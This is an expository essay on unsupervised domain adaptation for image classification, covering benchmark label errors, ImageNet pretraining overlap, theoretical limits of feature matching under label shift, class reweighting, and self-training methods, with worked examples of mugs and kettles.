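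VisDA's ceiling is harder to state because it depends on the network. In 2017 the organisers trained AlexNet on labelled target images, and it scored 87.3 per cent on the COCO crops. Ringwald and Stiefelhagen trained on the same real images in 2021 and got 85.7 per cent with AlexNet, 94.7 with ResNet-50 and 95.8 with ResNet-101. They describe this as a test of how well a network can fit the domain, which suggests they scored each network on its training images, while the organisers used held-out ones.

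Ringwald and Stiefelhagen also say that VisDA results already approach the score of a target-supervised model. They cite the VisDA paper and the 2019 paper on CAN, but ran no adaptation methods on VisDA themselves. The claim depends on the target-supervised model chosen for comparison. A method that scored 87 per cent would nearly match AlexNet but fall almost nine points short of ResNet-101. VisDA in 2021 probably had more room for improvement than Office-31's easy tasks, although its 12 classes are few and easy to tell apart.

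Classification accuracy can also reach 100 per cent while a large domain shift remains. Bousmalis and colleagues trained on computer renderings of 11 objects and tested on photographs of the same objects in cluttered scenes, where the network had to name each object and estimate its orientation. The source-only model named 47.3 per cent of the objects correctly, DANN 99.9 per cent, and both their own method and the target-supervised model 100 per cent. But their method's orientation estimates were wrong by 53 degrees on average, against 6 degrees for the target-supervised model.

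### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Bousmalis and colleagues left Office-31 out of their evaluation because of its labels. In their appendix, they complain that the backpack class contains two laptops, that the motorcycle class contains things other than motorcycles, and that some classes show an object in only one pose. Office-31 has a class for bikes but none for motorcycles, so the motorcycle example may refer to Caltech-256, another dataset they criticise in the same passage. They showed pictures from the backpack class but did not count the errors in Office-31.

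Ringwald and Stiefelhagen did the counting five years later. They went through the Amazon domain, which Saenko and colleagues had collected automatically from the shop's website, and found several problems:

- Some pictures have the wrong label or barely relate to it, such as a laptop in the backpack class or an icon for an extended warranty among the computers.
- 71 images are exact duplicates of others.
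- Many pictures show several objects from the list of classes, for example a monitor, keyboard and mouse in front of a computer, but have a single label.
- Some classes mean different things in different domains. "Desk chair" covers only office chairs in the camera domains but many kinds of seat in the Amazon domain.
- Some Amazon pictures show the object in a room and not on a white background, so labelled source images already resemble the target.

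Ringwald and Stiefelhagen replaced 834 of the 2,817 Amazon pictures, or 29.6 per cent, with new product images and kept the total the same. They replaced 86.6 per cent of the desktop computers and 69.4 per cent of the hole punchers, a class that included punch cards, but only 2.1 per cent of the calculators. The replaced pictures included duplicates, ambiguous scenes and pictures in the wrong setting as well as wrongly labelled ones, so these figures don't measure the share of wrong labels.

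They then ran four adaptation methods and a source-only model three times each on both versions. RSDA-DANN and RSDA-MSTN add a pseudo-label loss to matching methods, and SymNet trains adversarially on features and categories together.

| Method | Original average | Cleaned average | Gain over source-only, original | Gain over source-only, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 79.8 | 83.2 | | |
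| RSDA-DANN | 88.5 | 93.2 | 8.7 | 10.0 |
| RSDA-MSTN | 90.6 | 94.9 | 10.8 | 11.7 |
| SymNet | 88.2 | 93.5 | 8.4 | 10.3 |
| CAN | 90.1 | 94.8 | 10.3 | 11.6 |

Cleaning raised every score, but it raised the adapted models more than the source-only model. The label errors had therefore made the gain look smaller than it was, contrary to what a critic of the benchmark might expect. Suppose 20 per cent of the target labels are wrong, and two models recognise 90 and 70 per cent of the objects. If neither happens to agree with the wrong labels, they score 72 and 56 per cent, and a true lead of 20 points shrinks to 16.

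The cleaning has the strongest effect when Amazon is the target. On the webcam-to-Amazon task, the source-only model's accuracy rose from 63.9 to 74.1 per cent and SymNet's from 72.0 to 89.2. RSDA-MSTN classified 37 per cent of the desktop computers correctly before the cleaning and 94 per cent afterwards. On the original pictures, it misclassified 23 per cent of the computers as monitors, which often appeared in the same pictures. This was its most common mistake on them.

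When Amazon is the source, the results are mixed. The pictures in realistic settings ought to have made adaptation easier, so removing them should reduce the gains. On Amazon to webcam, the four methods' lead over the source-only model fell from 15.7–20.1 points to 14.2–16.0. But on Amazon to DSLR, all four gains grew by 0.9 to 2.4 points. The source-only scores also varied by about a point between runs, so this comparison provides little evidence that leaked target-like images inflated the published gains.

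VisDA has similar faults. Ringwald and Stiefelhagen found trucks labelled as cars, crops too blurred to identify, and pictures labelled "car" with a horse or motorcycle in front. The synthetic knives include cleavers and axes, while the real ones are mostly kitchen knives. The two researchers think such errors explain why even ResNet-101 could not fit VisDA's real images perfectly, although it fitted 99.9 per cent of the synthetic ones. That seems plausible, but they published no cleaned version of VisDA, so they could not measure the effect on adaptation as they did for Office-31.

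Some later papers test on the cleaned data. *Bures Joint Distribution Alignment with Dynamic Margin for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022), for example, includes the refurbished Office-31 among its benchmarks. Others still use the original. *Confusing Pair Correction Based on Category Prototype for Domain Adaptation* (2024) calls Office-31 "inherently clean" and adds artificial errors, in one experiment by changing 40 per cent of the labels to other classes at random. The real errors are concentrated in classes such as computers and punchers, so this procedure adds random noise to labels that already contain non-random noise.

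### ImageNet as an extra labelled source

UDA is supposed to use labels from the source only, but most researchers who work on Office-31 or VisDA start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. *Divide to Adapt* (2022) describes a typical setup, with ResNet-50 for Office-31 and ResNet-101 for VisDA, both pretrained on ImageNet. Bousmalis and colleagues object that this pretraining adds another source domain to the experiment.

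The objection matters most for VisDA, whose purpose is to test whether labels on computer renderings are enough to classify photographs. A typical experiment has these steps:

1. The network learns to classify labelled photographs from ImageNet, which include airliners, sports cars and mountain bikes.
2. The researcher replaces its last layer with one that has 12 outputs, for VisDA's classes.
3. The network trains on labelled renderings and unlabelled photographs.
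4. The researcher tests it on photographs.

After the first step, the network's features already separate photographs of aeroplanes from photographs of cars. Adaptation then only has to attach VisDA's class names to groups of photographs that pretraining has largely formed. The network has also learned from labelled real photographs of some of the same things, so the result doesn't show that synthetic labels are enough.

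The comparison with the source-only model is still fair as long as both start from the same weights, and the gain is a real difference between two procedures. But the gain may depend on ImageNet pretraining. Training on grey renderings alone can overwrite the features that the network learned from photographs, while also training on target photographs can help preserve them. In that case, part of what looks like adaptation is the recovery of features the network had at the start.

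Some results from Ringwald and Stiefelhagen fit this explanation. They made a synthetic domain for the 31 Office classes from untextured renderings. A source-only ResNet-50 trained on it scored 8.0 per cent on the webcam photographs, not far above the 3 per cent expected from guessing, while CAN scored 89.7. The ResNet-50 had been pretrained on photographs, so training on the renderings probably damaged its ability to recognise objects such as mugs and keyboards. The gain of more than 80 points therefore reflects the weak baseline as much as the method. Ringwald and Stiefelhagen didn't run the same comparison from random weights, which would have shown how much of the gain depends on ImageNet pretraining.

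Adaptiope, a dataset of 36,900 images in 123 classes, was designed to reduce the overlap with ImageNet by avoiding its classes where possible. On Adaptiope's hardest task, from renderings to customers' photographs, CAN scored 60.7 per cent and the source-only model 2.0. CAN's lower score could mean that ImageNet helped less, but Adaptiope also has four times as many classes as Office-31 and finer distinctions between them, such as bicycle and motorbike helmets, which would lower any method's score. The overlap also remains considerable, since backpacks, acoustic guitars and sewing machines are classes in both datasets.

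Neither Bousmalis and colleagues nor Ringwald and Stiefelhagen counted the classes or images that ImageNet shares with Office-31 or VisDA, so the size of the overlap's effect on published gains is unknown. There is also evidence that adaptation can work without ImageNet pretraining. The digit experiments use small networks trained from scratch. The experiment with 11 rendered objects apparently did too, and in it DANN raised classification accuracy from 47.3 to 99.9 per cent. However, the renderings and photographs showed the same objects, which made the task much easier than recognising an unfamiliar aeroplane.

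### What a small controlled test can isolate

Defenders of small benchmarks can reply that a dataset need not be realistic to test whether a mechanism works. Bousmalis and colleagues chose their tasks partly for this reason. They distinguish low-level differences between domains, such as noise, resolution, lighting and colour, from high-level ones, such as the types of object and their poses. Their method assumes that the domains differ mainly at the low level, but Office-31 mixes both kinds of difference. MNIST-M suits the purpose much better because it differs from MNIST only in its colours and backgrounds, so a method's gain on it can't be due to a change in the digits.

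A test like this can show which part of a method produces its gains. The network of Bousmalis and colleagues has one encoder shared by both domains and a private encoder for each. A decoder reconstructs every image from its shared and private features together. One loss pushes the shared and private features apart, and another, either MMD or a DANN-style domain classifier, makes the shared features of the two domains alike. The task classifier uses only the shared features, so in principle the background can go into the private ones.

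On MNIST-M, Domain Separation Networks scored 83.2 per cent, against 77.4 for DANN alone and 56.6 for the source-only model. Removing the loss that separates shared from private features lowered accuracy to 80.3, and lowered it by 1.1 to 2.2 points on the other three tasks. Reconstructing images from the shared features alone also showed the mechanism directly. For MNIST-M, the reconstructions looked much like the plain source digits. This check would be far less clear on mislabelled photographs of office furniture.

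Controlled tests can also show that a method doesn't work. CORAL, which aligns covariances, beat the source-only model by only 1.1 points on MNIST-M and fell 1.5 points below it from synthetic digits to SVHN. Such tests are also easy to repeat. Bousmalis and colleagues reran the four DANN experiments of Ganin and colleagues, and DANN again beat the source-only model on all four. The sizes of the gains were less stable. On the traffic signs, for example, the gain was 7.8 points instead of 9.6. Bousmalis and colleagues also used some target labels to choose their settings, a common practice that a real user, who has no target labels, could not copy.

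The digit results are good evidence that matching can remove a change of colour, background or rendering style. They don't show how large the gain will be on another problem, because the test was designed to exclude most of the ways matching could fail. Bousmalis and colleagues assume that high-level properties have similar distributions in both domains. A shop that adapts from studio pictures to customers' snapshots can't count on this, because its customers may own different kinds of mug and photograph them in different proportions.

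Cleaner data alone does not fix this limitation. On Adaptiope, CAN averaged 75.2 per cent with ResNet-50, against 35.5 for the source-only model, so the gains persist on a larger dataset with careful labels. Much of that lead comes from the four tasks that involve renderings. On the other two, CAN gained 17.9 points from product pictures to customers' photographs and 6.9 in the opposite direction. Ringwald and Stiefelhagen also gave every class 100 images in each domain. This makes the scores fairer to small classes, but it means that the source and target always have the same class proportions, the condition under which matching is safest. They note that researchers could selectively remove images to study imbalanced classes.

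## The case that matched features fail when class proportions differ

Most benchmarks keep class proportions nearly equal across domains, but a shop might train on a catalogue with as many kettles as mugs and then sort customers' photographs in which mugs outnumber kettles nine to one. Critics of distribution matching have proved that it must cause errors when proportions differ in this way, and that the errors increase as the matching improves.

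### A 90/10 target in numbers

Suppose that shop's source images are half mugs and half kettles, and the 1,000 target images are 900 mugs and 100 kettles. Suppose also that training succeeds completely, so the classifier makes no mistakes on the source, and the source and target features have exactly the same distribution.

Half of the source images are mugs, so the classifier labels half of them as mugs. Its labels depend only on the features, which have the same distribution in the target, so it also labels 500 target images as mugs and 500 as kettles. But the target contains only 100 kettles. Even if the classifier labels all of those correctly, it mislabels 400 mugs as kettles, so its accuracy is at most 60 per cent.

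Wu and colleagues proved a general version of this result for two classes. If the source error is zero and the features match exactly, the target error is at least the difference between the two domains' class proportions, which here is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. They also tested this on artificial data with almost the same proportions, a 50/50 source and a 10/90 target. The source-only model scored 89.4 per cent and DANN scored 59.1, just under the maximum of 60 that the bound allows. When they balanced the target classes, DANN scored above 99 per cent.

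The result also holds when the source classifier is imperfect. In any domain, the share of images that a classifier labels as mugs differs from the true share by at most its error rate. After exact feature matching, the predicted share is the same in both domains, but the true shares are 50 and 90 per cent, so the source and target errors must add up to at least 40 percentage points. A classifier that labels 70 per cent of images as mugs could at best have an error rate of 20 per cent in each domain.

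### The lower bound on joint error

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a bound that also covers imperfect matching. It uses the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence. If a coin toss chooses a domain and one image is drawn from it, the JS divergence between the two domains' class proportions is the average information, in bits, that the image's class gives about which domain was chosen. It is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if the domains have no class in common. The JS divergence between feature distributions is defined the same way, with the image's features in place of its class. The JS distance, written d below, is the square root of the divergence.

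For every feature extractor and every classifier on top of it,

source error + target error ≥ ½ × (d(labels) − d(features))²

on the condition that d(labels) is at least as large as d(features). When the features differ more than the labels do, the theorem gives no bound.

Matching makes d(features) smaller, which makes the right-hand side larger. Errors must follow even if the shop's network starts with perfect features, with all mugs in one region and all kettles in another, whichever domain they came from. A domain classifier could still beat chance by answering "target" for every mug and "source" for every kettle. It would correctly classify 90 per cent of the target images and 50 per cent of the source images, or 70 per cent overall. This advantage comes entirely from the class proportions. DANN nevertheless trains the feature extractor to push the domain classifier's accuracy down towards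 50 per cent, which it can only do by moving target mugs in among the source kettles or by blurring the difference between mugs and kettles in both domains.

### Why the bound is loose

Averaging the 50/50 source and the 90/10 target gives proportions of 70/30. In bits, the divergence between the labels is

½ × [0.5 log₂(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.3)] + ½ × [0.9 log₂(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.3)] ≈ 0.147

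With exact matching, d(features) is 0, and the bound is half of this, about 7.3 per cent. Zhao and colleagues don't state the base of their logarithm, but they give the divergence a range of 0 to 1, which is its range in bits. Natural logarithms would lower the bound to about 5.1 per cent. Both figures are far below the 40 per cent found by counting, and the steps of the proof account for the difference:

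1. The classifier computes its predictions from the features, so the predictions can't carry more information about the domain than the features do. The predicted class proportions in the two domains are therefore at most d(features) apart.
2. Within one domain, the JS distance between the true and the predicted proportions is at most the square root of the error.
3. Going from the true source proportions to the predicted ones, across to the predicted target proportions and then to the true ones gives d(labels) ≤ √(source error) + d(features) + √(target error).
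4. Turning the sum of two square roots into a sum of two errors introduces the factor of ½.

In the shop's case, most of the loss occurs in step 2. The true target proportions are 90/10 and the predicted ones are 50/50, a difference of 40 points, but the JS divergence between them is only 0.147. With no source error and exact matching, step 3 therefore guarantees only that the target error is at least 14.7 per cent. Step 4 halves this bound because it is tight only when the source and target errors are equal, and here the source error is zero.

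The JS version also covers partial matching. The distance between the shop's label distributions is 0.383. If matching stops when the features are 0.2 apart, the bound falls to 1.7 per cent, and at 0.383 it reaches zero. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound isn't necessarily the tightest. It greatly underestimates the error, so it is best read as proof that some error is unavoidable.

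Using separate feature extractors for the source and target leaves the bound unchanged, as Zhao and colleagues also proved. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extended the bound to any number of classes and to CDAN, which gives the domain classifier the features multiplied by the class probabilities. The multiplied features determine the predicted class, so if they match exactly between source and target, the predicted class proportions must match too.

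### How matching enlarges the third term

DANN reduces the first two terms of the Ben-David bound, the source error and the distance between the domains. Wu and colleagues point out that reducing both necessarily raises the third term, λ, the lowest combined error a single classifier can reach on the two domains, if the class proportions differ and a perfect classifier existed initially.

In the shop's example, λ is 0 for the original images if some classifier can tell mugs from kettles in all the photographs. After exact matching, every classifier on the features has a combined error of at least 0.4, so λ is at least that large. Training has raised λ while reducing the other two terms of the bound to zero.

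Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* without relying on class proportions. They proved that λ for classifiers built on a fixed feature extractor cannot be lower than λ for the whole network family, in which the feature extractor can vary. A feature extractor may discard information needed only to classify target data.

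### Relaxed alignment

Good target predictions don't require exact matching. The shop's classifier needs target mugs to land where there are source mugs, but the proportions can differ. Johansson and colleagues argue that the important condition is that the source covers the target. In their example, the MMD between source and target is larger when the source covers the target completely than when part of the target has no source data near it. Minimising MMD would therefore select the second case, although only the first has enough data to be solvable.

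Wu and colleagues turned this idea into a training method, asymmetrically relaxed alignment, which requires the target density at every point in feature space to be at most 1 + β times the source density, for some β ≥ 0. Setting β = 0 gives ordinary matching. The condition is asymmetric because it limits how far the target density can exceed the source density, but not the reverse.

In the shop example, mugs make up 90 per cent of the target and 50 per cent of the source, a ratio of 1.8, so a perfect solution becomes possible once β is at least 0.8. In one version of the method, the domain classifier scores a batch of source features by how much they look like target features, and the domain loss uses only the top 1/(1 + β) of them. With β = 0.8, this is 55.6 per cent of the batch. The network can satisfy the loss by keeping all the source mugs (50 per cent of the batch) and a few kettles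 (5.6 per cent), a mixture that is 90 per cent mugs, like the target. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that sorting small batches this way has no strict justification, but they found that it worked.

A large β weakens the guarantee on target error. Even in the favourable case where every target image connects to the source through a chain of similar images, the guarantee is only that target error is at most (1 + β) times the source error. With a source error of 5 per cent, this limit is 9 per cent for β = 0.8 and 25 per cent for β = 4. The limit rises with β because target images may be concentrated where the source classifier makes mistakes.

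On the artificial data, all five relaxed versions reached at least 99.5 per cent with β = 4, against 59.1 for DANN. Smaller values were less reliable. With β = 0.5, which is too small in theory, the sorting version still scored 99.9, but another averaged 66.0 and varied by more than 40 points between runs. On real digits with all ten classes in both domains, relaxing could also lower accuracy. From USPS to MNIST, DANN scored 81.9 per cent and the six relaxed versions scored between 58.5 and 78.8. A user would therefore want to know how much the class proportions differ before choosing β, but has no target labels to measure this with.

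Relaxing the condition also doesn't ensure that the network learns the right solution. Putting target mugs among source kettles can satisfy the relaxed condition, and Wu and colleagues rely on the chain assumption to rule this out. They say it is an open question how to guarantee the desired alignment with any adversarial method of this kind.

### Generalized label shift and class weights

Another approach is to match the features of each class separately, so that target mugs match source mugs and target kettles match source kettles. Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, proved that under label shift no feature extractor can match both the individual classes and the domains as wholes, provided that no class's feature distribution is a combination of the others'. For example, if mugs have the same feature distribution in both domains, and so do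 kettles, then a domain with a larger share of mugs must have a different overall distribution, unless mugs and kettles have the same features.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues match feature distributions within each class rather than overall. Their assumption, generalized label shift, is that each class has the same feature distribution in the source and the target. Ordinary label shift assumes this of the images themselves, which fails when the source consists of renderings and the target of photographs. The assumption about features is at least compatible with a perfect classifier, whatever the class proportions.

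They also proved that if generalized label shift holds, the sum of the source and target errors is at most twice the error on the worst source class. For example, a classifier that gets 90 per cent of mugs and 80 per cent of kettles right in the source keeps those rates in the target. On the shop's data, its source error is 15 per cent and its target error is 11 per cent, which add up to 26 per cent, below the limit of 40. The bound has to depend on the worst-class error because features that are the same for every image also satisfy generalized label shift, even though they cannot separate the classes.

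Matching target classes directly requires target labels. Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead weight each source class by its proportion in the target divided by its proportion in the source. In the shop example, the weights are 1.8 for mugs and 0.2 for kettles. Under generalized label shift, the weighted source features have the same distribution as the target features. Conversely, if these distributions match, generalized label shift holds, provided that each class occupies its own region of feature space and that region is the same in both domains. This is a strong condition because it already assumes that target mugs are not in the kettle region.

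The weights come from two things that a user can measure, the classifier's mistakes on the source and its predictions on the target. Here are the shares of all source images for the classifier just described:

| | True mug | True kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted mug | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Predicted kettle | 0.05 | 0.40 |

On the target, this classifier calls 83 per cent of images mugs and 17 per cent kettles. If a is the weight for mugs and b the weight for kettles, then

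0.45a + 0.10b = 0.83

0.05a + 0.40b = 0.17

The solution is a = 1.8 and b = 0.2, so the target is 90 per cent mugs, although counting the raw predictions gives 83. Solving such equations exactly is unstable when there are many classes and few images. Tachet des Combes and colleagues therefore look for the best-fitting weights that are non-negative and make the target proportions add up to 1.

They put these weights into DANN to make IW-DANN (IWDAN in their paper), which trains as follows:

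1. Every class starts with a weight of 1.
2. In each batch, the domain loss counts a source image in proportion to the weight of its class. Target images all count equally.
3. The classification loss gives more weight to rare source classes, so that each class matters equally.
4. The program keeps a running table of source predictions by true class, along with the average prediction on the target.
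5. After each pass through the data, it solves for new weights and averages them half and half with the old ones.

Once the weights are right, the source data given to the domain classifier is effectively 90 per cent mugs, and the classifier cannot tell source from target if the features are perfect. IW-CDANN makes the same changes to CDAN. The extra computation is small.

An ablation supports the theory's explanation of the failure. Tachet des Combes and colleagues removed 70 per cent of the source images from half of the digit classes, and DANN averaged 83.2 per cent accuracy on the resulting tasks. With the true weights, reweighting only the classification loss raised this to 84.5, while reweighting only the domain loss raised it to 94.4. The damage therefore came almost entirely from the matching step. On 100 other digit tasks with varying class proportions, the estimated weights improved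 on DANN by an average of 6.6 points, most of the 8.1-point gain from the true weights. All of these results are each model's best test accuracy during training, which a user without target labels could not identify.

The method can also keep wrong weights. Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved that if the source error is zero and the features match under some set of weights, the procedure returns those weights, whether or not they are correct. If the shop's network matched the domains exactly while both weights were still 1, it would label half of the target images as kettles. The equations would then give weights of 1 again, and training would settle on the 40 per cent error that the method is supposed to prevent. Updating the weights from the start makes this less likely. In their digit experiment, the weights kept moving towards the true values but didn't fully reach them.

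### Limits of the theory

Matching features can still beat training on source data alone when class proportions differ, despite the lower bound on its error. If the proportions change from 50/50 to 55/45, exact matching results in at least 5 points of error, but a source-only model with 70 per cent accuracy has 30 points of error, so matching could still help a great deal. Even after Tachet des Combes and colleagues subsampled half of the source classes, DANN beat the source-only model by 83.2 to 75.7 per cent on digits, 52.9 to 49.0 on VisDA and 51.8 to 51.3 on Office-Home. Larger shifts can reverse this. When Wu and colleagues removed five of the ten digits from the target, DANN fell below the source-only model in three of four tests.

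Real training also doesn't match features exactly. The digit classes that lost 70 per cent of their images make up roughly 23 per cent of the source. If they are about half of the target, a model with exactly matched features and no source errors could reach at most about 73 per cent accuracy. DANN's best score of 83.2 per cent is well above that limit, so its features were probably some way from an exact match at that point. Zhao and colleagues found that DANN's target accuracy on digit tasks rose quickly and then slowly declined, while its source accuracy kept improving. They attribute the decline to overtraining the feature extractor and the domain classifier. That fits the theory, but they plotted accuracy, not the distance between the features, so other kinds of training instability could have contributed.

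When class proportions are equal, the lower bound is zero, but matching can still fail. Johansson and colleagues give an example with two equally common classes, where the data are points in a square and the class depends only on whether a point is in the upper or lower half. The source fills the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and the target fills the other two. If the feature extractor keeps only the vertical position, the classifier is perfect in both domains. If it keeps only the horizontal position, the source error is still zero and the features match exactly, but every target prediction is wrong, because points on the left are in the upper half in the source and the lower half in the target.

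The bound therefore gives little information about context shift or design shift, which can occur while class proportions stay the same. It does not predict success or failure on photographs from another country. The corrections also become unreliable under these shifts. If the shop's customers own unfamiliar kinds of mug, the classifier might recognise only 60 per cent of target mugs instead of 90. It would then call 56 per cent of target images mugs, and the equations above would give weights of about 1.03 and 0.97. The method would estimate that the target is 51 per cent mugs when it is really 90 per cent.

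These results also do not rule out other uses of unlabelled target images, such as estimating class proportions. The bound holds for every classifier, but it guarantees errors only when the source and target features are close together. A method that trains on its own predictions for target images need not bring the features of the two domains closer.

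## The case for spreading labels through similar images

Wu and colleagues used chains of similar images to explain when matching works. Self-training relies on the chains directly, without the matching. A label can pass from a studio picture of a mug to a bright snapshot, and from there to a darker one, even though the studio picture and the dark snapshot have little in common.

### Pseudo-labels and FixMatch

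In plain pseudo-labelling, a network trains on the labelled images, predicts a class for each unlabelled image, and then trains on those predictions as if they were labels. Usually only predictions above a confidence threshold count. A network learns little from being told what it already predicts, so most modern versions make the task harder by altering the images. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, use two altered copies of every unlabelled image, one to produce the pseudo-label and one to learn from it:

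1. Each batch holds 64 labelled images and 448 unlabelled ones. The labelled images contribute an ordinary classification loss.
2. The network classifies a lightly altered copy of each unlabelled image, usually flipped at random and shifted by up to 12.5 per cent.
3. If the highest class probability is at least 0.95, that class becomes the pseudo-label. Otherwise the image adds nothing to the loss.
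4. The network classifies a heavily altered copy of the same image, with random distortions and a blanked-out square. The loss is log(1/p), where p is the probability it gives to the pseudo-label.

Suppose the network gives a snapshot a probability of 0.97 for "mug" on the light copy and 0.60 on the heavy one. The pseudo-label is "mug" and the loss is 0.51. If the light copy had scored 0.80, below the threshold, the snapshot would not have contributed to the loss at that step. Few images pass the threshold early in training, and more pass as the network becomes more confident, so training starts with the easy images without any schedule.

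Sohn and colleagues designed FixMatch for semi-supervised learning, where labelled and unlabelled images come from the same distribution. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it reached 94.9 per cent accuracy with 250 labels. Their ablations show that the method depends strongly on the heavy alterations. When they used light alterations for both copies, accuracy peaked at 45 per cent and then collapsed to 12 per cent. Lowering the threshold far below 0.95 reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 points, which suggests that a few good pseudo-labels help more than many doubtful ones.

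The results also depend on which images are labelled. With one labelled image per class, FixMatch reached a median accuracy of 78 per cent when those images were the most typical of their classes. With untypical images, accuracy stayed at 10 per cent, no better than guessing. Domain adaptation could face the same problem, because its labelled images come from the source and may be untypical of the target.

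### Noisy Student and SENTRY

FixMatch takes its pseudo-labels from the network it is training, which is inaccurate at first. Noisy Student (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019, *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*) first trains a separate "teacher" network on the labelled images. The teacher labels clean copies of the unlabelled images, and a "student" network at least as large trains on both sets. During this training, the images are distorted and parts of the student network are randomly switched off. The student then becomes the next teacher, and the cycle repeats.

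The noise gives the student something to learn. The pseudo-labels are the teacher's full class probabilities, so without noise a student identical to the teacher would already fit them perfectly. In one test, a network trained only on labelled images scored 84.0 per cent on ImageNet. A student trained with noise scored 85.1 per cent, and one trained without noise on the unlabelled images scored 84.3 per cent.

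The largest version used about 300 million unlabelled images and raised ImageNet accuracy from 85.5 to 88.4 per cent. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen for their difficulty, accuracy rose from 49.6 to 83.7 per cent. This is a large gain under a kind of shift, but it isn't a UDA result because the unlabelled images came from a general collection, not the test domain.

Prabhu, Khare and colleagues (2020) argue in *SENTRY* that confidence is a poor guide under domain shift, and that a prediction is more trustworthy if it stays the same when the image is altered. Their UDA method therefore replaces the confidence threshold with a vote among three altered copies of each target image. If most copies get the same class as the original, training makes the network more certain about one of them. If most get a different class, training makes it less certain, so that it doesn't settle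 on a probable mistake. SENTRY also samples the classes evenly, using pseudo-labels for the target images, and rewards varied predictions.

SENTRY's accuracy depended heavily on how it selected target images. Going from clip art to sketches in DomainNet, it scored 79.5 per cent, but accuracy fell to 68.8 when Prabhu and colleagues made the network more certain about every target image. Selecting images by vote but leaving out the step that lowers certainty gave 77.7. The vote was right only 75 to 80 per cent of the time, and using true target labels instead to decide which predictions to trust raised accuracy to 86.3.

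Self-training doesn't always beat matching on the standard datasets. In the comparisons by Prabhu and colleagues, FixMatch scored 59.0 per cent on Office-Home and 64.9 on VisDA, while the matching method MDD scored 68.1 and 74.6, and SENTRY scored 72.2 and 76.7. FixMatch improved on the source-only scores of 46.1 and 41.0, but it may have done worse than the other two methods because it was built for labelled and unlabelled images from one distribution.

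### A worked graph

A small invented example shows how labels spread. The source has two labelled images, a studio mug and a studio kettle. The target has six snapshots, showing a mug and a kettle each in bright light, in shade and in the dark. A link joins two images if permitted alterations can turn both into the same picture. The links form two chains:

- studio mug – bright mug – shaded mug – dark mug
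- studio kettle – bright kettle – shaded kettle – dark kettle

The source images keep their labels, and any two linked images must get the same label. The table lists the source-only model's predictions and their confidence, then the labels after spreading.

| Target image | Source-only | All links present | Bright–shaded mug link removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright mug | mug (0.98) | mug | mug |
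| Shaded mug | mug (0.55) | mug | kettle |
| Dark mug | kettle (0.96) | mug | kettle |
| Bright kettle | kettle (0.98) | kettle | kettle |
| Shaded kettle | kettle (0.97) | kettle | kettle |
| Dark kettle | kettle (0.97) | kettle | kettle |
| Correct | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

When every link is present, only the correct labelling satisfies the rule. The dark mug gets the right label although it looks nothing like the studio mug. Class proportions don't affect the result either. If the target contained 500 more dark mugs, each linked to the first, they would all be labelled as mugs, whereas exact feature matching would label many of them as kettles.

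Without the link between the bright and shaded mugs, the shaded and dark mugs have no connection to a labelled image. Labelling both as mugs or both as kettles would satisfy the rule, so the outcome depends on the network's initial predictions. FixMatch would accept the dark mug's wrong pseudo-label, because its confidence of 0.96 passes the threshold, and ignore the shaded mug's correct one. Some heavily altered copies of the dark mug look like the shaded mug, so the network would learn to label the shaded mug a kettle too. It would then give fewer correct answers than the source-only model.

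An extra link can also cause errors. If the dark mug and the dark kettle looked similar enough to be linked, the correct labelling would violate one link, but so would a labelling that calls the dark mug a kettle, so counting violated links would not distinguish the two.

### The expansion theorem

Cai and colleagues proved a general version of this argument. They divide each class into subpopulations and give each of these a source part and a target part. Their example is poodles eating dog food in the source and labradors eating meat in the target. The theorem needs four conditions:

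- A teacher trained on the source picks the correct class in every source part more often than any other class, by a margin of at least γ. It may be wrong everywhere on the target.
- No subpopulation's share of the target is more than r times its share of the source.
- Under the correct labelling, a permitted alteration can change the class of fewer than a fraction μ of all images.
- The data satisfy the expansion property.

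Expansion concerns the size of neighbourhoods. The neighbourhood N(A) of a set of images A contains A itself and every image of the same subpopulation with a link to it. For some c greater than 1, every set A that holds at most half of a subpopulation must satisfy

P(N(A)) ≥ min(c × P(A), 1)

where P counts the source and target parts equally. With c = 2, the darkest tenth of the mug pictures must have a neighbourhood that covers at least a fifth of them. An island breaks the condition, because its neighbourhood is no larger than the island.

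The learner considers only classifiers whose predictions change under permitted alterations for at most a fraction μ of images, and among these it picks the one that agrees best with the teacher on the source. The target error then satisfies

target error ≤ max((c + 1)/(c − 1), 3) × 8rμ/γ

The proof has three steps:

1. Within one subpopulation, consider the images whose prediction is stable but differs from the majority's. Any neighbour outside this group must have an unstable prediction, since two linked images with stable predictions share an altered copy and therefore a label. Expansion makes the number of such neighbours grow with the group, while the learner allows few unstable predictions. The group must be small.
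2. Nearly every subpopulation therefore has one dominant label. The learner stays close to the teacher on the source, and the teacher favours the correct class by γ, so the dominant label can be wrong only in a small share of the source.
3. Moving from shares of the source to shares of the target multiplies the error by at most r.

The bound on target error is 5.4 per cent when r = 1.8, as when mugs go from 50 to 90 per cent, and γ = 0.8, c = 2 and μ = 0.001. Class proportions affect the bound only through r, whereas exact matching makes at least 40 points of error unavoidable for the same shop. But the bound is loose. Raising μ to 0.01 increases it to 54 per cent, which guarantees almost nothing, and lowering c to 1.1 while keeping μ at 0.001 increases it to 38 per cent.

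*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) introduced this form of expansion. Its result for domain adaptation requires pseudo-labels that are already mostly correct on the target, so that the correct ones can override the wrong ones nearby. Cai and colleagues only require the teacher to be informative on the source, which is a big improvement when the shift is severe.

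They also proved that a third, unlabelled collection can supply missing links. The shop could reconnect its isolated group of images by adding unlabelled web photographs of mugs in ordinary indoor light.

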